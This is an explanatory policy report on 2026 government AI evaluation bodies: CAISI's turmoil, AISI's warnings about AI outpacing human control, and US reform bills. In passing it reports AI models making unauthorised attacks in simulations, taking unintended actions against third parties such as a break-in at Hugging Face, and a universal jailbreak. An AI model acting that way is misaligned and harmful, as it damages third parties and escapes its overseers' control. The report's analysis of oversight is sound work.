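Private auditors can hire at market rates and are harder for a president to silence. But the companies they examine would usually pay them, so an auditor known for harsh reports may find little work. Licensing helps if the government can revoke the licence of an auditor who overlooks serious problems, though that still requires officials who know enough to notice what the auditor missed.

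### The US center loses its director, twice

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name in June 2025, four months after Kyle did the same in Britain. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the AI industry's main government contact for testing. It kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center therefore had to look for risks in American companies' models while also defending those companies against foreign regulation.

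Collin Burns was director of CAISI for four days in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House forced him out after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His employment history was public, so either nobody had checked it or somebody senior objected late.

Chris Fall replaced Burns about a week later. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He later spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, and then became a senior adviser to the deputy commerce secretary. The Commerce Department said he would bring "the scientific leadership needed" to make the United States the world leader in evaluating models, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*

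Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official indicated that the appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head while he looked for a permanent one. He was still doing both jobs in November.

While Fall ran the center, officials seem to have wanted its expertise more for fixing decisions about Anthropic's models than for making them. Transformer cites a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, none of whom worked at the center. Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, he held technical meetings with the company about restoring access.

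### The halt to public reports

In May 2026, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Budd's letter of 26 June cites a Wall Street Journal article about the change, published on 9 June, three days before Lutnick's directive to Anthropic.

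During the dispute over Fable 5, a government team that had tested the model could have told the public how serious Amazon's bypass was. Instead, people outside government had to rely on accounts from Anthropic, Amazon and independent experts, some of whom had a commercial interest in the answer.

Despite the halt, the center published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, as well as a joint report with AISI on Kimi K3, which AISI posted on its website on 23 July. Both reports found that the Chinese model trailed the best American ones. A government may have good reasons to be more careful with results on American models, because the tests can involve trade secrets and unreleased products. But if it publishes only its findings about foreign competitors, readers can't tell whether those models are unusually unsafe or whether American ones fail the same tests.

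Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Budd had already argued for openness, saying that published findings help other researchers. He also wanted the center and the NSA to work together. It seems sensible for the NSA to run the tests that depend on secret attack methods and for the center to publish what it safely can.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

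On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The president described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promised four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor its models in training and use, and stop them from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways
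- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) likewise describes the arrangement as voluntary. The arrangement's most useful element is the board committee, because an auditor's warning would reach people who can overrule the managers responsible for a launch. The Accord gives the government no comparable role. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards among themselves. ABC News adds that the administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their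 promises.

Trump also signed an order that day telling officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, which dates from 2017, used the new term by the next day. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its second new name in sixteen months, but the description of its work stayed much the same.

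Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names its leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump also made his "AI czar"
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
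- Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management

The force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its main task is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World", but it must also report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, where most of the government's model testers work. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, so the NSA's view of a model can reach the president more easily than the center's can.

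### Political interference or access to power

By early November, officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke to ABC News anonymously to protect current staff. In October, the administration had also planned to move three of the center's senior people to that office.

Critics worry that political staff could change or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such jobs. The center's recent history supports this concern. Within about six months, the White House removed its director because of a past employer, and the administration blocked its reports and left it without a permanent head.

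Other people quoted by ABC News see an opportunity, because being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. There is evidence for this argument too. The center's formal independence helped it little in June, when people with better access to Trump made the decisions even though the center had tested the models. Transformer describes the June decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among his advisers and several business leaders, and an evaluator that stays out of such a contest is likely to have little influence on the result.

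Both accounts could be right, since White House officials might listen to the center more and also let it say less in public. That would be an improvement if the officials acted on what they heard, but nobody outside could tell whether they had. An informal arrangement makes it even harder to tell because it leaves few records of what the center reported, who changed it and what the White House decided.

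Like the center, AISI is close to political leaders. The British government's announcement of AISI's first trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, introduces Jade Leung as the prime minister's AI adviser first and AISI's chief technology officer second. AISI's director in 2025, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA. But AISI kept publishing unwelcome results. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had, although OpenAI gives it access to models and helps fund its research programme. It had also published a detailed account of its own failed test in August.

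This habit protects AISI to some extent, because people would notice if the reports stopped, but no law prevents a British minister from ordering the same halt.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office published it the next day (Prime Minister's Office, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and AISI also posted it (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

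The letter was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models, and the directors thought that full self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

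These statements describe a trend and a lack of evidence, not a measurement that crossed a threshold. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* connects the warning to AISI's finding that progress on cyber tasks has sped up. That finding is only indirect evidence about whether AI can run a research programme on its own, so the directors were right to be uncertain.

Burnham responded within a day. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* press release lists what he announced:

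- a Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair
- an attempt to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027
- proposals from AISI for international standards, due before the next G20 meeting in Miami
- an offer of AISI's expertise to other countries

The compact would cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

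It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. The previous week, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said AI tools had helped the attackers. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The Financial Times described AI as "largely peripheral" for him when he took office in July.

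AISI had published its estimates of faster cyber progress months before its directors wrote to the prime minister. Their four-page letter gave a conclusion to someone who could act on it, just after an attack had made the subject urgent, and it prompted a decision. It might have had less effect a fortnight earlier. NTIA's 2024 strategy had instead envisaged thresholds that would prompt a decision automatically.

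The contrast with Washington partly reflects the difference between the two leaders. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". An identical letter from the center to Trump might have achieved nothing, even if its director had been free to publish it.

### What influence at home does not provide

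Britain's announcements give AISI no new power over companies. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered help with independent evaluation, which they can decline. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider AISI highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out. But they warn that its way of working has come under threat because it relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories.

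The risk became visible in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* includes a reply from a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who did not deny the report but said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

Anthropic is among the companies most in favour of outside testing, and its chief executive welcomed AISI's creation in 2023. If even Anthropic can skip a test, the British government cannot count on access. And if the American government's secret framework limits what developers can share abroad, good relations between AISI and the company would not be enough to secure it.

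In ITPro, Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, suggests that Britain consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That might work for a product sold to British customers, but it would put less pressure on a company that uses a model only internally or has no plans to sell it in Britain.

### Sharing the work between countries

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up organisations like AISI, often with British help. Most of them lack the resources to test every important model, and having them all run the same tests would achieve little.

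Their main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as a network of AI safety institutes. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice for evaluations. AISI also has agreements with individual partners. Its 2024 agreement with the US institute provided for joint tests, shared access to models and staff exchanges. In May 2026, AISI and the new Australian AI Safety Institute agreed to share research findings and work together on evaluation methods. On 30 June, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety and security.

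Institutes can share methods and software much more easily than access to unreleased models, because each company decides which governments receive that access. Some results are also classified. An institute in a smaller country may therefore learn how AISI tests for a dangerous ability without learning which unreleased model has it. Any institute can download open-weight models, so they are a natural choice for joint work.

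Joint work also offers some protection against political pressure. AISI published the report on Kimi K3 on its website about six weeks after the American center had reportedly been told to stop publishing. If one government suppresses a finding, a partner that took part in the test may still be able to release it, but a partner that did so without permission would probably not be invited to the next test.

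The network has no authority over its members, and it can't replace a missing member. Most of the leading closed models are American, so if the US center shares less, the other members lose information they can't easily get elsewhere.

### The American reform proposals

Lawmakers have responded to the center's troubles with two kinds of bill. Some would protect the existing center, and others would build a regulator.

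| Proposal | Where the evaluator would sit | New powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | In NIST | None over companies | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026 and sent to committee |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | In NIST, with a study of moving it | None immediately | House Science Committee considered it in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | In the Commerce Department, outside NIST | Licenses auditors, which developers must hire | Draft, not introduced as of July 2026 |
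| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluators inside companies, liability for developers, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |

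**Writing the center into law.** The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, sponsored by two Republicans and two Democrats, would require NIST to establish the center under its old name within 90 days. If it passed, a later administration would need Congress's approval to abolish the center, but could still choose a compliant director or neglect the center's work.

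The bill would keep the center advisory. The center would help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices", and it would assess AI systems using only public information or what companies chose to provide. The bill lists 17 functions, including red-teaming, curating a list of priority occupations for AI training, and studying how AI could help fight fraud. A staff of 20 to 30 could do few of these well. Congress might protect the center better by giving it fewer tasks and an explicit right to publish.

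**Moving the center out of NIST.** The AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill behind the $20 million budget proposal, would require a study of whether the center should become a separate office in the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments instead. Transformer notes that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in a successful industry's products. The Energy Department has experience with national security and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing.

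A move would have drawbacks, though. NIST has a reputation for technical neutrality and does not regulate the companies it works with. The War Department buys AI for military use and has fought Anthropic in court, so companies might not see it as neutral. A move would also take staff time away from testing models. And it is not clear that NIST was the problem, since the White House removed Burns and could have done so in any department.

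**Licensed auditors.** The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would direct the relocated center to license private auditors. Developers would have to retain an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. This would make the outside evaluation promised in the Accord mandatory and give the government a say in who is qualified to do it. The draft lost most of its Democratic support because it would also override many state AI laws.

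The three strongest proposals came later in the year. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least strict. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before release. This would write into law the licensing that critics saw in the events of June. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

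None of these bills had become law by 4 December 2026. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that change in this field tends to come in short bursts after long lulls, usually when something frightening has happened.

### Whether the evaluator should also enforce

An evaluator that also has enforcement powers can act on its test results. ABC News draws a comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. When AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, it could neither require OpenAI to fix the problem nor check the final version. An evaluator with the power to delay a release could have required a fix and checked the final version.

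Road safety is an easier case, however, because testers can buy a car from a dealer without the maker's cooperation. Evaluators of unreleased models depend on the company to be candid, and fear of a fine can make it less so. An evaluator that has to defend every finding in court may also test only what the law covers, and publish more slowly.

A body that approves models also has an interest in defending its past decisions. If it cleared a model that was later involved in an attack, a thorough investigation would expose its mistake as well as the developer's. Rotating staff between approving models and investigating incidents would not remove this problem, because the organisation's reputation would still be at stake.

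How much enforcement discourages sharing is uncertain, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. The threat of restriction seems to have led Anthropic to promise the government earlier access to its models after the June directive. Three months later, AISI, which makes no such threats, reportedly did not get Anthropic's latest model, so an evaluator can't count on access just because it poses no threat. These cases show only whether companies handed over models, not whether engineers volunteered bad news, which fear of penalties would affect most.

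American transport shows one way to separate the two roles without leaving the evaluator powerless. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can compel evidence, but it can't punish an airline or change a rule. When it sends a safety recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

An AI evaluator set up this way would have a legal right of access to models and records, and a regulator would have to answer its findings by a deadline. Ninety days is too long when open-weight models may be only a few months behind, so urgent findings would need an answer within days. The evaluator would also need to be able to publish a summary once security officials had removed dangerous details. Their review would need a time limit, because otherwise a government could keep a finding secret by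 never finishing the review.

The arrangement costs more than a single agency because the regulator needs enough technical staff to understand what the evaluator sends it. Britain could build it fairly cheaply around AISI by giving the institute a right of access and leaving penalties to another body. The United States would have more to do, because a new regulator would compete with the center for the same few specialists, and the center would first need a permanent director and permission to publish.
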